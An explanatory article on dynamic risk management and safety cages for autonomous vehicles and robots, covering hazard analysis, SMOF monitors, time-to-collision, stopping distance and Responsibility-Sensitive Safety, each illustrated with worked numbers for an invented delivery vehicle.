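# Dynamic risk management of AI systems: measuring risk during operation and adding safety cages

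## What dynamic risk management and safety cages are

In dynamic risk management, an automated machine estimates the risk of what it is about to do, tracks what it can still do safely, and adapts its behaviour while running to keep the risk acceptable. A safety cage is an independent layer around a function trained from data. It combines a monitor, which detects when the machine is about to break a limit, with an intervention, such as emergency braking, which stops it from doing so. Engineers are developing both for mostly the same kinds of machines, such as driverless vehicles and mobile robots, in which a trained function does work that is hard to program by hand and that nobody can fully verify beforehand.

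In an invented example, a driverless delivery vehicle travels down a street at 10 m/s (36 km/h). A learned controller (the main function, trained from data) uses camera images to steer and set the speed. A separate sensor measures the distance to whatever is in front, and its signal bypasses the learned controller. A pedestrian is standing in the lane 20 m ahead.

### Harm, risk and safety integrity

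*Safety aspects* (ISO/IEC, 2014), a guide for people who draft standards, defines harm as injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment. A hazard is a potential source of harm, such as a vehicle rolling towards a person, whether or not anyone gets hurt. Risk combines the probability of harm with its severity. The probability depends on how much people are exposed to the hazard, whether a hazardous event occurs, and the chance of avoiding or limiting the harm. For the delivery vehicle, a school street at eight in the morning raises the exposure, snow lowers the chance of avoiding a collision, and speed makes the injury worse. The guide defines safety as freedom from risk that is not tolerable, so a safe machine may still carry some risk. How much is tolerable depends on the current values of society, which the vehicle's sensors cannot measure.

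A safety function is something a system must do to prevent a particular hazardous event or to soften its consequences. The International Electrotechnical Commission, in an overview of its functional-safety standard IEC 61508 (IEC (2022)), gives the example of a pressure vessel: when the pressure rises to 2.6 bar, a valve should open in 2 seconds. That settles what has to happen. Safety integrity is the other half of the requirement, the probability that the function works when the plant needs it, and engineers grade it in four safety integrity levels (SIL). A SIL 1 function cuts the risk by a factor of between 10 and 100. Each further level moves both ends of the band up tenfold, to between 10,000 and 100,000 at SIL 4. If an accident that kills one person would otherwise happen about once in 10 years, a function with a reduction factor of 80 stretches that to about once in 800 years. The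 accident is no milder when it comes. (A factor of 80 is SIL 1 by IEC's table, although a caption beside it puts the figure in the SIL 2 band.)

A safety function for the delivery vehicle might be to apply the brakes when the vehicle is travelling at 10 m/s and the distance sensor reports an obstacle nearer than 15 m. The definition of the function comes from the hazard analysis, and its level comes from the risk assessment.

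### Why a learned controller resists proof

People usually argue that a system is safe by comparing the finished system with a specification written before it was built. Even in ordinary engineering, the specification is a weak point. The IEC cites a study by the Health and Safety Executive, the British regulator, which found that the specification was the primary cause of 44% of 34 incidents involving control systems.

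A learned function has no complete specification. According to the US National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), the training examples are the specification, and it will always have gaps because nobody can collect data for every possible combination of camera image and laser scan. Safety then depends on assuming that the function is smooth, meaning that between two examples it gives an answer somewhere between the two correct ones. Engineers can't easily write the missing requirement by hand either, because it is not clear how to state that an image contains a car in terms that could be used in a proof.

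The second obstacle is that neural networks are hard to inspect. An engineer can read a conventional braking program line by line and trace each requirement to the code that implements it. A neural network's behaviour depends on a large number of numerical weights, and reading them reveals very little. Mathematicians can prove some narrow properties of networks, such as that sufficiently small changes to the pixels don't change the output, but according to the National Academies these methods do not scale to large networks, and verification has to rely on testing.

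Tests can also miss faults. One system for telling bears from dogs relied on snow in the background, which a test set full of bears in snow would never have exposed. Training also tends to improve accuracy on common cases by allowing more errors on rare ones. This is a problem for vehicles, because their worst accidents may well come from rare cases.

Rueß and Burton (2022) point out in *Safe AI* that older safety engineering also relied on a responsible human to take over and on a well-defined operating context. Autonomous machines lose both. For example, an automatic emergency brake has to react faster than any person could, and no one can list in advance everything that may happen on a street. Schneider, Reich and colleagues (2024) conclude in *Dynamic Risk Management in Cyber Physical Systems* that a safety concept will typically have to move responsibility for safety from the learned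 part to elsewhere, because the specification is missing and there is no means to analyse the trained model.

### The worst case and the actual case

A static safety concept handles uncertainty by assuming the worst case. During development, engineers assess the risk of each event that could result from a failure in different situations, and the worst event determines how strict the protection must be. The result then stays fixed. In Fraunhofer's *The Story of Resilience, Part 4* (2023), Mario Trapp, who directs the Fraunhofer Institute for Cognitive Systems in Germany, compares such protection to the light barriers that guard factory machines. He puts Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a well-known set of distance rules for automated driving, in the same class. RSS is more sophisticated than a light barrier but just as inflexible, because one of its main parameters, the maximum deceleration,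 is fixed when it should differ between dry, wet and snowy roads.

The delivery vehicle shows what the inflexibility costs. Its stopping distance is

*d = v·t + v²/(2a)*

where *v* is the speed, *t* the delay before the brakes bite and *a* the deceleration. Let the delay be 0.5 s, and let the brakes manage 5 m/s² on a dry road and 2 m/s² on snow. At 10 m/s the vehicle then needs 15 m to stop in the dry and 30 m on snow. With the pedestrian 20 m away, it has 5 m to spare on the dry road and hits the pedestrian on snow. A static concept has to hold on snow too, so wherever people may appear at 20 m it caps the speed at 8 m/s, the highest speed from which the vehicle can stop on snow in that distance. The cap applies in July as well. A dynamic concept permits 10 m/s on the dry road and drops to 8 m/s when the snow comes.

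Losing 2 m/s is tolerable, but pessimistic assumptions add up, and some stop a machine altogether. Trapp describes a passenger shuttle in a crowd that would never get going again if it had to stop whenever pedestrians came too close. He proposes keeping that rule above 5 km/h and switching to a different approach at standstill, where the shuttle edges into gaps while monitoring whether the people nearby are paying attention and moving aside.

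Researchers disagree somewhat about what to call this. Schneider and colleagues write of making systems "safety aware", by analogy with a human operator who judges risk on the job. Trapp is more sceptical, and uses an approach he had published with Schneider as his example. A machine that computes a collision probability is applying a formula, and engineers decided beforehand that following the formula leads to acceptable risk. As he puts it, "we reason about risk and define rules that the system will follow", and he thinks engineers should continue to do that reasoning. His reading fits the definitions better, since tolerable risk is a social judgement. It also makes the safety argument easier to make, because engineers have to defend a set of rules, which they can examine before the machine leaves the factory.

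### The loop

Schneider and colleagues at Fraunhofer's institute for experimental software engineering organise dynamic risk management as a repeating cycle. They adapt the cycle from research on self-adaptive systems, in which programs monitor, analyse, plan and execute using a stored model of themselves and their surroundings. They split the analysis step into one part for risk and one for capabilities.

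| Step | Receives | Delivers | In the delivery vehicle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor | Readings from the machine's sensors and internal health checks; information from roadside equipment, the cloud or partner machines | A description of the surroundings and of the machine's own condition | Pedestrian at 20 m, speed 10 m/s, road dry, camera working |
| Assess risk | The situation and the behaviour the machine intends | A risk rating for each intended behaviour | Holding 10 m/s: high. Slowing now: low |
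| Assess capabilities | The machine's condition, the weather, the guarantees that partner machines offer | What the machine can still do safely | Brakes can deliver 5 m/s² |
| Plan | Both assessments | New limits and settings that keep the risk acceptable at the least cost in performance | Cap the speed at 5 m/s until the lane is clear |
| Act | The new limits and settings | Changed behaviour | The learned controller slows the vehicle |

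Dynamic risk assessment, the second row, treats the machine as a black box and assesses consequences. Its designers have to choose which features of the situation matter, project them into the future under stated assumptions, and rate the result. Dynamic capability assessment covers the machine and its partners. The authors' own tool for it is the conditional safety certificate, a set of guarantees that hold only under listed conditions.

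Both assessments are needed. A dead sensor reduces the vehicle's capability, but whether that matters depends on where the vehicle is. In an empty yard, the vehicle may be able to keep operating with the fault, whereas a safety concept based on the worst case would have stopped it.

Schneider and colleagues also sketch a logical architecture with two channels. One contains the vehicle's normal function, and the other contains the two assessments and the planner. Perception sits between the channels and supplies both. The normal channel may well have its own safety rules about distance, such as RSS, and the second channel then adjusts their parameters, which would otherwise stay as the developers set them.

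If the camera software overlooks the pedestrian, the learned controller keeps its speed, and the risk assessment may not detect the danger because it relies on the same software. The delivery vehicle therefore has a separate distance sensor.

The paper presents all this as a vision and a framework for organizing many approaches. It is not a finished method that a manufacturer could buy and apply, and according to the paper, work on the whole loop is only beginning.

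### The last layer

Schneider and colleagues acknowledge that parts of the loop may never reach the safety integrity that standards require. Risk assessment in particular may use learned models, and they consider it an open research question whether safety measures for such models can be as effective as those for conventional software. Capability assessment is easier, since simple yes-or-no logic can handle much of it.

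Their answer is to arrange the protection in layers. The outer layers are sophisticated but fallible, and they keep the machine out of dangerous situations. The last layer is simple, and engineers build it by traditional methods so that safety can depend on it. Ideally it rarely acts. A safety cage can be this last layer. In the delivery vehicle, it consists of the distance sensor, a comparison with a threshold and a command to the brakes, which is simple enough for an engineer to check completely. When the cage intervenes, it brings the vehicle to a safe state, in this case a standstill. In other machines, a verified fallback controller that is simpler than the learned one takes over and keeps the machine moving.

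The vehicle needs both the loop and the cage. With the cage alone, it could drive at 10 m/s towards every pedestrian its learned controller missed and brake hard at 15 m, which is impractical for a delivery service and unpleasant for the driver behind. The cage is needed because the pedestrian's life would otherwise depend on models that nobody can verify.

Combining the two is difficult because the cage's braking threshold depends on how slippery the road is. If the threshold is set for snow, the cage brakes at 30 m, so a pedestrian at 20 m triggers it even on a dry road and the benefit of measuring the road is lost. If the cage uses the loop's estimate of a dry road when the road is snowy, it brakes only at 15 m and the vehicle hits the pedestrian at about 7.7 m/s. The component that supplies the road condition is therefore partly responsible for safety and needs a matching level of integrity.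 Trapp similarly requires that, for safeguards that adapt, engineers prove during development which parameter values are safe in which situations. In practice, that probably means a handful of proven settings, with the strictest as the default.

Rueß and Burton accept that a safe channel beside the learned one, with a monitored switch between them, can take the learned part off the safety-critical path. But they think such reductions to conventional engineering suit only a rather small class of systems and will not carry over to machines that are truly autonomous and keep learning. This broader objection is strongest where no simple safe action exists. A car can simply brake for a pedestrian, but stopping halfway through a merge onto a fast road creates a hazard of its own.

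### Where the two ideas came from

Safety cages are older than dynamic risk management. In *Using Artificial Intelligence Technology in Failsafe Realtime Systems*, Nejdl, Neuhold and Theuretzbacher (1987) described a prototype safety module for ELEKTRA, an electronic railway interlocking, with some 100 to 200 safety assertions written as rules. The module is an early form of what functional-safety engineers call a safety bag, a separate monitor that forces safe, though not necessarily correct, behaviour. The Simplex architecture, which *Connected Dependability Cage Approach for Safe Automated Driving* (Aniculaesei et al., 2023) credits to Sha, pairs an unverified controller with a safe one. *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022) likens it to a driving instructor's car with two steering wheels and two sets of brakes. Heckemann, Gesell and colleagues (2011) brought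 the safety cage to car software. Their reason, according to the review *Safely Entering the Deep* (2018), was that if a simple cage meets the demanding automotive integrity level, the manufacturer can develop the complicated function under ordinary quality management.

Trapp, one of Heckemann's co-authors, proposed dynamic safety management seven years later with Weiß and Schneider (2018). In this approach, a car monitors itself, uses safety models while driving and adapts. Schneider's 2024 loop develops this idea. But according to *State of the Art on Self-adaptive Systems* (2025), designers still estimate risk mostly by hand before a system goes into use, and self-adaptive systems rarely use risk estimates to choose actions.

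## Turning a hazard analysis into rules a running system can check

Before a machine goes into use, engineers do a hazard analysis to decide which harms it should watch for and where the limits lie. They search systematically for ways the machine could hurt someone, rate each one and choose what should prevent it. A fence or a rule for the operators handles many of these hazards better than the running system could. For the rest, engineers must write conditions that a computer can test many times a second.

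### Severity, exposure and controllability

Carmakers rate hazards according to ISO 26262, the automotive derivative of IEC 61508. *Safely Entering the Deep* summarises the procedure, which combines ratings for exposure (how likely the vehicle is to be in a situation where a failure would matter), controllability (whether the driver could still prevent the harm) and severity. Together, these ratings determine an automotive safety integrity level (ASIL) from A to D, where D requires the most rigorous development. Hazards rated below A need only normal quality management. For machinery such as factory robots, Wolny, Vock and colleagues (2025) name ISO 12100 as the key standard for finding hazards and assessing risk in *The need for systematic approaches in risk assessment of safety-critical AI-applications*.

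Controllability is hard to rate for the delivery vehicle because it has no driver. *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* (2018) points out that the standard was written for conventional cars, with a person at the wheel and functions such as airbags and stability control. Koelln (2023) concludes that the hazard analyses in ISO 26262 are no longer enough on their own for autonomous vehicles. One supplement is systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA), which examines how the parts of a system control one another and so also finds hazards that arise when nothing has broken. In *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS*, Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2020) suggest using STPA for safety requirements and want engineers to start from the whole transport service, including roadside sensors and cloud systems.

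The ASIL stays fixed after development, but the three ratings behind it can change from minute to minute on the road. Exposure is the easiest to update. During development it is an estimate of how much of its working life the vehicle will spend near pedestrians, but on the road the vehicle can check whether a pedestrian is 20 m ahead. Severity depends largely on the impact speed, which the vehicle can calculate, and partly on who gets hit, which is much harder to establish. Controllability has to be judged by the vehicle's own abilities instead of a driver's. Good brakes help with both severity and controllability. Schneider and colleagues accordingly describe the capabilities that a system should track as those that affect controllability or reduce severity.

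### From 1,623 deviations to four rules

Researchers at LAAS-CNRS, a laboratory in Toulouse, France, developed the Safety Monitoring Framework (SMOF), an unusually detailed method for turning hazards into rules. Masson (2019), in *Safety Monitoring for Autonomous Systems*, describes its use on a robot that checks airport runway lights at night. An arm at the robot's side carries a light sensor 15 to 20 cm above the lamps. The operator waits at the end of the runway and can't see the robot.

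The team first drew the robot's missions as sequences of messages between operator and robot, then applied guide words such as "no" and "other than" to each message. For example, "load map" combined with "other than" means that the operator loads the wrong map, and the robot may drive through a prohibited zone. With 47 messages and 24 conditions, the analysis produced 1,623 deviations. Of these, 97 could do some harm, and the team condensed them into 10 hazards. They addressed five through operating rules, such as requiring the control tower to confirm which runway the robot will check, and one through the mechanical design. The monitor covers the remaining four: dangerous speed, failure to clear the runway, entry into a prohibited zone, and collision.

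On an earlier robot, a mobile arm made by Kuka, a monitor could handle 7 of 13 safety conditions. In these two cases, the monitor covered about half of what the analysis had found. The hazard analysis can also go out of date, and Bloomfield and colleagues recommend reviewing it periodically during operation and whenever someone updates a safety-related component.

### How SMOF builds a rule

SMOF turns each hazard left to the monitor into a safety invariant, a logical condition on observable variables that must always hold. "The robot must not go too fast" becomes *v < v*ₘₐₓ. Any state that violates the invariant is catastrophic, and the method assumes there is no way back from it. Engineers then choose a margin *m* below the limit, which creates a warning region:

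- safe: *v < v*ₘₐₓ *− m*
- warning: *v*ₘₐₓ *− m ≤ v < v*ₘₐₓ
- catastrophic: *v ≥ v*ₘₐₓ

The machine can't get from a safe state to a catastrophic one without passing through the warning region. The margin has to cover the worst case, including the physics of the machine and the time the monitor takes to detect the crossing and react.

Next, engineers list the interventions available to the monitor, with the effect and preconditions of each. Braking, for example, stops *v* from rising, but only if the robot has just entered the warning region. If the robot has been there for a while, its speed may already be so close to the limit that inertia will carry it over.

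A program then searches for a way to assign interventions to warning states that passes two tests. The team writes both in temporal logic, and a model checker, a tool that examines every possible sequence of states in a model, verifies them:

- safety: *AG ¬cata*
- permissiveness: *AG EF s*, for every non-catastrophic state *s*

The first formula means that no sequence of events ends in a catastrophic state. The second means that, from any state it reaches, the machine can still get to every state that isn't catastrophic. Without the second formula, the program could propose keeping the brakes on forever, because that satisfies the first.

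Most of the problems at the airport concerned permissiveness. With an emergency stop as the only intervention, the collision rule was safe but useless, because the robot would halt whenever anything came close, including the lamps it was there to measure. The team added a laser scanner to the arm so that the monitor could tell low obstacles from tall ones. They also added a second intervention that prevents the robot from steering towards the lamps. The rule about prohibited zones failed because the robot cannot leave by itself after an emergency stop at the edge of a zone. Masson settled for a weaker requirement, *EF s*, under which the robot only has to be able to reach every state from its starting point, and a person must move it after such a stop.

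The proof depends on the accuracy of the model. *Specifying Safety Monitors for Autonomous Systems using Model-checking*, an early paper on the method by Machin and co-authors, assumes that the whole safety channel is free of faults and its sensors are perfect, and relies on redundancy and conventional verification to make that true. The automatic search can also fail. It found no solution for a more realistic model of the collision problem, which had 94 warning states where the simple one had 16. The team wrote the rules by hand and used the model checker to confirm them. The checker is still valuable in this role because people are better at proposing such rules than at checking every case.

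### The delivery vehicle's rule

The table applies the same steps to the invented delivery vehicle on a dry road, with illustrative figures.

| Step | Result |
|---|---|
| Harm | Injury to a pedestrian |
| Hazard | Vehicle moving towards a person in its lane |
| Observable variables | Distance to the nearest obstacle ahead, from the separate sensor; speed |
| Invariant | Never moving when the distance is zero |
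| Warning region | Distance below 15 m at 10 m/s |
| Permitted intervention | Full braking to a standstill |
| Permissiveness check | Vehicle can drive on when the lane is clear, and can approach a parked car slowly |

The last row shows why the simplest rule, braking at 15 m whatever the speed, doesn't work. A vehicle moving at 2 m/s can stop in 1.4 m, but the cage would stop it more than 13 m short of a parked car and hold it there until the car left. The warning region therefore has to shrink as speed falls.

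The rule also replaces "person" with "obstacle", since a distance sensor can't distinguish people from other obstacles. A valet-parking project in AIT's *Derive Safety Requirements for Automated Driving* began with almost the same goal of preventing collisions between automated vehicles and people. Its engineers used a fault tree to derive requirements for sensing, planning and acting, and the sensing requirements include locating the object.

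### Critical combinations of behaviour and situation

Whereas SMOF starts from what can go wrong in a mission, Adler and colleagues start from what a vehicle does and in which situation. *Safely Entering the Deep* describes their method as a structured, four-step way for engineers to find the most critical combinations of behaviour and situation. Engineers then build tailored safety supervisors, which are monitors that detect malfunctions that could cause such a combination.

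For the delivery vehicle, whether an action is critical depends on the situation it is paired with. Holding 10 m/s is harmless on an empty street but critical with a pedestrian ahead. Braking hard is the right response to the pedestrian, but it is critical when done for no reason with a lorry close behind. Pulling away is critical when someone is bending down in front of the bumper. A supervisor needs the forward distance sensor for the first critical combination, a plausibility check on the braking demand for the second, and a sensor that covers the blind spot under the nose for the third.

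Adler and colleagues acknowledge that tailoring may mean different systems need different supervisors, so there may be no single cage that a manufacturer can use everywhere. The number of combinations of behaviour and situation also grows quickly. Twenty behaviours in fifty situations make a thousand pairs, so engineers have to concentrate on the worst, and a pair they underrate gets no supervisor. *Systematic Specification of a Service Safety Monitor for Autonomous Vehicles* takes a related approach, deriving its rules from the vehicle's operational mode and its surroundings at the time of the hazard.

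The two methods complement each other because a search for critical combinations is good at finding the situations that need a rule, while SMOF is good at showing that the rule works and still lets the machine do its job.

### How far ahead to look

Schneider and colleagues distinguish operational, tactical and strategic time horizons, which for a vehicle correspond roughly to the next few seconds, a manoeuvre and a route. The rule in the table covers the next 2.5 s, the time the delivery vehicle needs to stop from 10 m/s. Passing a parked van may take ten seconds, and over that horizon the vehicle must allow for somebody who might step out from behind the van, by slowing down or waiting. Over the whole route, it can avoid the children by not using the school street at eight in the morning.

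A longer horizon allows a gentler response but relies on a less certain forecast. Monitor designs involve a similar choice. Masson contrasts a supervisor by Feth and colleagues with SMOF. The supervisor keeps an internal model of its surroundings and predicts how the situation may develop, whereas SMOF compares sensor values against thresholds. The supervisor can anticipate danger and choose among more elaborate responses, so it suits the longer horizons and the risk assessment in the loop, while thresholds suit the cage and the next few seconds.

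### What counts as acceptable

A fixed limit is the easiest criterion to check, because the vehicle is either inside the warning region or it isn't. But it treats a pedestrian waiting at the kerb the same as one running towards the lane if they are equally far away. A limit on probability can account for the difference. Engineers might, for instance, require the chance of a collision in the next three seconds to stay below one in a million. However, the vehicle then depends on a model of how pedestrians behave, and someone has to show that the model is accurate for very rare events.

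The third option is to compare the machine with a human driver. According to an industry white paper from BMW Group, verification and validation should demonstrate a "positive risk balance", which usually means that automated driving causes less harm overall than human driving. Engineers can check this for a fleet over many millions of kilometres, but a single vehicle cannot check it when it is 20 m from a pedestrian. Harm can also fall overall while rising for one group, such as cyclists. The comparison is more useful before release, as one of the quantitative targets in the safety argument. Engineers can then set the fixed limits so that the fleet should meet that target.

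A fixed limit is therefore the sensible choice for the cage. The choice is less settled for longer horizons. Schneider and colleagues list two unsolved problems, which are how to choose the risk factors and how to combine them into a criterion that separates safe from unsafe.

### Where the rules go wrong

Some hazards depend on something a simple monitor can't observe. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an emergency brake that should stop the car for a pedestrian but only slow it slightly for a moving vehicle. A laser scanner can't distinguish the two, and stopping for everything would make the car much less useful. A camera image contains the information, but extracting it takes a learned function, the kind of component the monitor was supposed to check.

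Engineers can sometimes replace a hazard they cannot observe with one they can. The airport team could not rely on the robot to clear the runway by itself in an emergency, partly because nobody can measure its remaining battery charge precisely. They made the operator responsible for fetching it, and the rule became that the robot must not move when it cannot report its position.

Rewriting a rule can also weaken it. The Kuka robot was not supposed to tilt an open box too far, but its monitor could not stop the gripper from picking up a box when it was already tilted. The team first limited the rule to places outside the storage area, because the team expected that parts would not fall far inside it. They later found a better solution, which was to add one intervention, a lock on the gripper, that made the original rule achievable. The example supports Masson's view that weakening a safety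 requirement is undesirable.

Margins are often too thin because someone has left out part of the reaction time. If the delivery vehicle's brakes take 0.8 s to bite, and not the assumed 0.5 s, a cage that acts at 15 m lets the vehicle hit the pedestrian at about 5.5 m/s. People also move. The airport team allowed for a pedestrian approaching at 5 km/h, and the same allowance would add about 3.5 m to the delivery vehicle's 15 m. (The example keeps 15 m because its pedestrian is standing still.)

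Finally, rules that are sound individually can conflict. Masson describes a car with one rule to brake when it gets too close to the car in front and another to speed up when the car behind gets too close. In dense traffic, both can apply at once. SMOF's last step is to merge the separate models and check that incompatible interventions never coincide. The model checker easily detects obvious conflicts, such as raising and lowering the same variable, but engineers have to list the less obvious ones. The four airport rules passed this check. For the delivery vehicle, a rule about traffic behind should never be able to cancel braking for a pedestrian, though it can make the vehicle slow down earlier.

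## Measuring collision risk from distance and speed

Engineers can calculate the number needed for a rule such as "brake when the distance falls below 15 m" using only positions, speeds and braking limits. These calculations need no training data, and a computer can repeat them many times a second. They are the simplest form of dynamic risk assessment because each one projects the current situation a few seconds ahead under a fixed assumption about how everyone will move. Most of their weaknesses come from that assumption.

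### Time to collision

Time to collision (TTC) is the time left until two road users collide if both keep their present speed and direction. *Scenario-Independent Criticality Assessment and Prediction for Vulnerable Road Users in Autonomous Driving* (2026) traces it to Hayward in 1972 and calls it the most widely used measure of how critical a situation is. When one vehicle follows another, it is the gap divided by the closing speed:

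*TTC = d/(v₁ − v₂)* if *v₁ > v₂*, and infinite otherwise

where *d* is the gap, *v₁* the speed of the vehicle behind and *v₂* the speed of the one in front. The delivery vehicle, travelling at 10 m/s with a pedestrian standing 20 m ahead, has a TTC of 2 s.

TTC can be infinite in a dangerous situation. Suppose the delivery vehicle follows a car at a distance of 1 m, both at 10 m/s. The gap isn't closing, so the TTC is infinite and there is no warning. If the car then brakes at 8 m/s², the two collide after half a second, just as the delivery vehicle's brakes begin to take effect. *Modeling driver's evasive behavior during safety-critical lane changes* (2022) lists this as a major shortcoming of conventional TTC, yet *PAVE* (2025), a dataset for evaluating production automated vehicles, uses the same definition and describes it as standard practice.

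Time headway does better here. It is the time the follower needs to reach the leader's current position, and it is only 0.1 s. According to *Probabilistic Uncertainty-Aware Risk Spot Detector for Naturalistic Driving* (2023), people take about 1 s to react on average, so a driver who keeps a longer headway than that still has some time to brake when the leader does. But headway does not depend on the leader's speed. A follower driving at 10 m/s has a headway of 2 s to a car 20 m ahead, whether that car is moving at the same speed or parked.

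TTC also works poorly for pedestrians crossing the road. Westhofen, Neurohr and colleagues (2021), in *Criticality Metrics for Automated Driving*, define it more generally as the time until two road users are predicted to collide, or infinity if they are not. If a pedestrian is on course to reach the lane half a second after a vehicle has passed, the TTC is infinite, even though they would collide if she hurried. Westhofen and colleagues therefore warn that TTC is much less valid at intersections. One variant calculates how close the two will come, and when. Another, worst-case TTC, covers every path that either could take, so it catches all critical situations but also flags many harmless ones. *Two-dimensional time-to-collision measures for articulated vehicles* (2025) extends the calculation to sideswipes involving lorries with trailers.

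There is no agreed threshold for time to collision (TTC). *Can listening to more neighbours help CAVs be faster and safer?* (2023) found values from 1 to 3 s in existing studies, and uses 0.75 s for connected automated vehicles and 1.5 s for cars with human drivers. These values separate risky traffic from safe traffic in an analysis. Whether one of them could be used to trigger the brakes depends on how well the vehicle can brake, which TTC does not include.

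### Stopping distance

The stopping distance, *d = v·t + v²/(2a)*, is the sum of two distances. During the delay *t*, the vehicle continues at its speed *v* and covers *v·t*. It then slows at a constant deceleration *a*, which takes *v/a* seconds at an average speed of *v/2*, so it covers another *v²/(2a)*. Doubling the speed doubles the first distance and quadruples the second.

Suppose the manufacturer now fits faster brakes, which take effect after 0.3 s instead of the 0.5 s assumed so far. At 10 m/s, the delivery vehicle covers 3 m during this delay. On a dry road, where it can brake at 5 m/s², it then needs 10 m to stop, for a total of 13 m. On a wet road, where it can brake at only 3 m/s², it needs 16.7 m after the delay, for a total of 19.7 m. These figures, like all those for the vehicle, are illustrative.

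Two related measures allow a more direct comparison with what the brakes can do. Time to brake is the time left before the vehicle must start braking, and required deceleration is how hard it must brake to avoid the collision. The table gives both for the pedestrian standing 20 m ahead.

| Measure | Dry road | Wet road |
|---|---|---|
| Time to collision | 2 s | 2 s |
| Stopping distance | 13 m | 19.7 m |
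| Distance to spare | 7 m | 0.3 m |
| Time to brake | 0.7 s | 0.03 s |
| Required deceleration after the delay | 2.9 m/s², of 5 available | 2.9 m/s², of 3 available |

The TTC is the same on both roads, but on the wet road the vehicle has almost no time left to act. A trigger at 1.5 s would start the braking at 15 m, which is early enough on the dry road, but on the wet road the vehicle would hit the pedestrian at about 5.3 m/s. The lowest safe TTC also depends on speed. It is the stopping distance divided by the speed, *t + v/(2a)*. On the dry road, this is 1.3 s at 10 m/s but 2.3 s at 20 m/s, so a threshold that suits a side street is too short for a main road.

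A system that always assumes a wet road keeps 19.7 m on dry days too, 6.7 m more than it needs.

### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

For a pedestrian who is standing still, the stopping distance is the right threshold. Behind a moving car it is too long, because the car in front also needs some distance to stop. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, give credit for that distance. The three worked at Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance technology, and their model, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), turns the legal duty of care into formulas. A careful driver, they argue, cannot prepare for everything that others might do, since driving would then be impossible, but must allow for reasonable mistakes. For a car that follows another in the same direction, the minimum safe distance is

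*dₘᵢₙ = max(0, v₁·ρ + ½·α·ρ² + (v₁ + α·ρ)²/(2b₁) − v₂²/(2b₂))*

with these symbols:

- *v₁* and *v₂*: the speeds of the rear car and the front car
- *ρ*: the response time of the rear car
- *α*: the greatest acceleration of the rear car during the response time
- *b₁*: the least deceleration that the rear car will apply once it responds
- *b₂*: the greatest deceleration that the front car is expected to apply

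The formula describes an unlucky case in which the front car brakes as hard as it can while the rear car is accelerating as hard as it can. After the response time, the rear car brakes, but only at its minimum rate.

Suppose both cars travel at 10 m/s. The rear car has a response time of 0.5 s, during which it accelerates at 2 m/s², and then brakes at a minimum of 4 m/s². The front car brakes at a maximum of 8 m/s². During the response time, the rear car covers 5 m plus 0.25 m for the acceleration, and reaches 11 m/s. It then needs 121/8 = 15.1 m to stop. The front car stops in 100/16 = 6.25 m. The safe distance is the rear car's total distance minus the front car's, or about 14.1 m.

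When the gap falls below this distance, the rear car must make what the paper calls a proper response: it may accelerate at no more than *α* during the response time, and must then brake at *b₁* or harder until the distance is safe again or it has stopped. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove by induction that a car that always does this never hits the car in front. Each dangerous period starts from a safe distance, the response prevents a collision during the period, and the period ends when the distance is safe again or the rear car has stopped.

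The proof holds only if the front car brakes no harder than *b₂*, a limit the rear car cannot measure. Assuming a higher value is safer but makes the rear car keep a longer distance. If *b₂* is infinite, the last term disappears and the distance in the example grows to 20.4 m, as if every car ahead were standing still. Mobileye's researchers think regulators should set the values, and they allow for different values on wet roads, ice and snow.

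### What a simple rule allows others to check

Koopman, Osyk and Weast (2019), in *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World*, found a case that the formula does not cover. The proof assumes that the front car can brake harder than the rear car, so that the gap is smallest when both have stopped. If the rear car can brake harder, the cars can collide while braking even though their calculated stopping points are in the right order. Suppose the delivery vehicle, braking at 5 m/s², follows a loaded van that can brake at only 3 m/s². Both travel at 10 m/s, the response time is 0.5 s and the delivery vehicle does not accelerate. The formula gives a safe distance of zero, but the gap shrinks by almost 1 m before the speeds match. Koopman and colleagues add a term for this case.

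Intel, which owned Mobileye, supported the work, and Weast was on its staff, so the authors had little reason to look for faults that weren't there. The finding also supports the main argument for RSS, that outsiders can check a rule short enough to fit on one line. The authors needed only school-level mechanics to find the gap and say exactly when it matters, which nobody could do with a learned controller. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) has since applied formal verification to RSS, with separate safety theorems for cars travelling in the same direction and cars approaching each other. According to Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues, the alternative is to show by driving that fatal errors occur less than once in a billion hours, which would take about 30 billion miles and would have to be repeated after every change to the planning software.

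Even a proven formula can give an unsafe distance if its inputs are wrong. Koopman and colleagues note that worn brakes, puddles, slopes and curves can lengthen a stop, and that stopping distance depends on the patch of road under each tyre, which may be icy when most of the lane is clear. At 25 m/s (90 km/h), a car on ice needs to be more than half a kilometre behind a car that still has good grip, a gap people wouldn't accept in good conditions. They propose proving the distance separately for bounded sets of conditions, such as flat dry roads or icy hills, and letting the vehicle switch between the sets.

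### The formula against recorded traffic

The choice of parameters can matter more than the formula. *Temporal Logic Formalisation of ISO 34502 Critical Scenarios* (2024) uses RSS to find pairs of cars in drone recordings of German motorways that start at a safe distance and then come too close. Its parameters roughly reproduce a German rule of thumb that the distance in metres should be half the speed in km/h. At 100 km/h, the formula gives 48 m and the rule gives 50 m. Intel's *Parameter Discussion*, from its RSS software documentation, suggests more cautious starting values: a response time of 1 s, an acceleration of 3.5 m/s², and braking of 4 m/s² for the rear car and 8 m/s² for the front car. With these values, the formula gives about 104 m at the same speed.

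Much of the extra distance comes from assuming that the rear car might be accelerating. Intel shows that at 50 km/h, with a response time of 2 s, an assumed acceleration of about 4 m/s² doubles the safe distance from 40 m to about 80 m. In the worked case above, ruling out acceleration would reduce the distance from 14.1 m to 11.3 m. Intel decided against using the car's own plans to rule it out, partly because the software would also have to account for unintended acceleration, such as rolling down a slope. It suggests assuming instead that no car accelerates beyond the speed limit.

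People keep shorter distances than many such rules require. *Quantification of Actual Road User Behavior* (2022) compared 14.3 million data points from the Waymo Open Motion dataset with a safety-distance rule. Just over half of the drivers followed it strictly, and most of the others deviated from it only slightly. The average compliance score was 0.867, where 1 means full compliance. Some of the lowest scores result from errors in the data, such as overlapping vehicle detections. Schneider and colleagues cite a study of German motorways by Naumann and co-authors and conclude that human drivers break the rules of RSS itself quite often.

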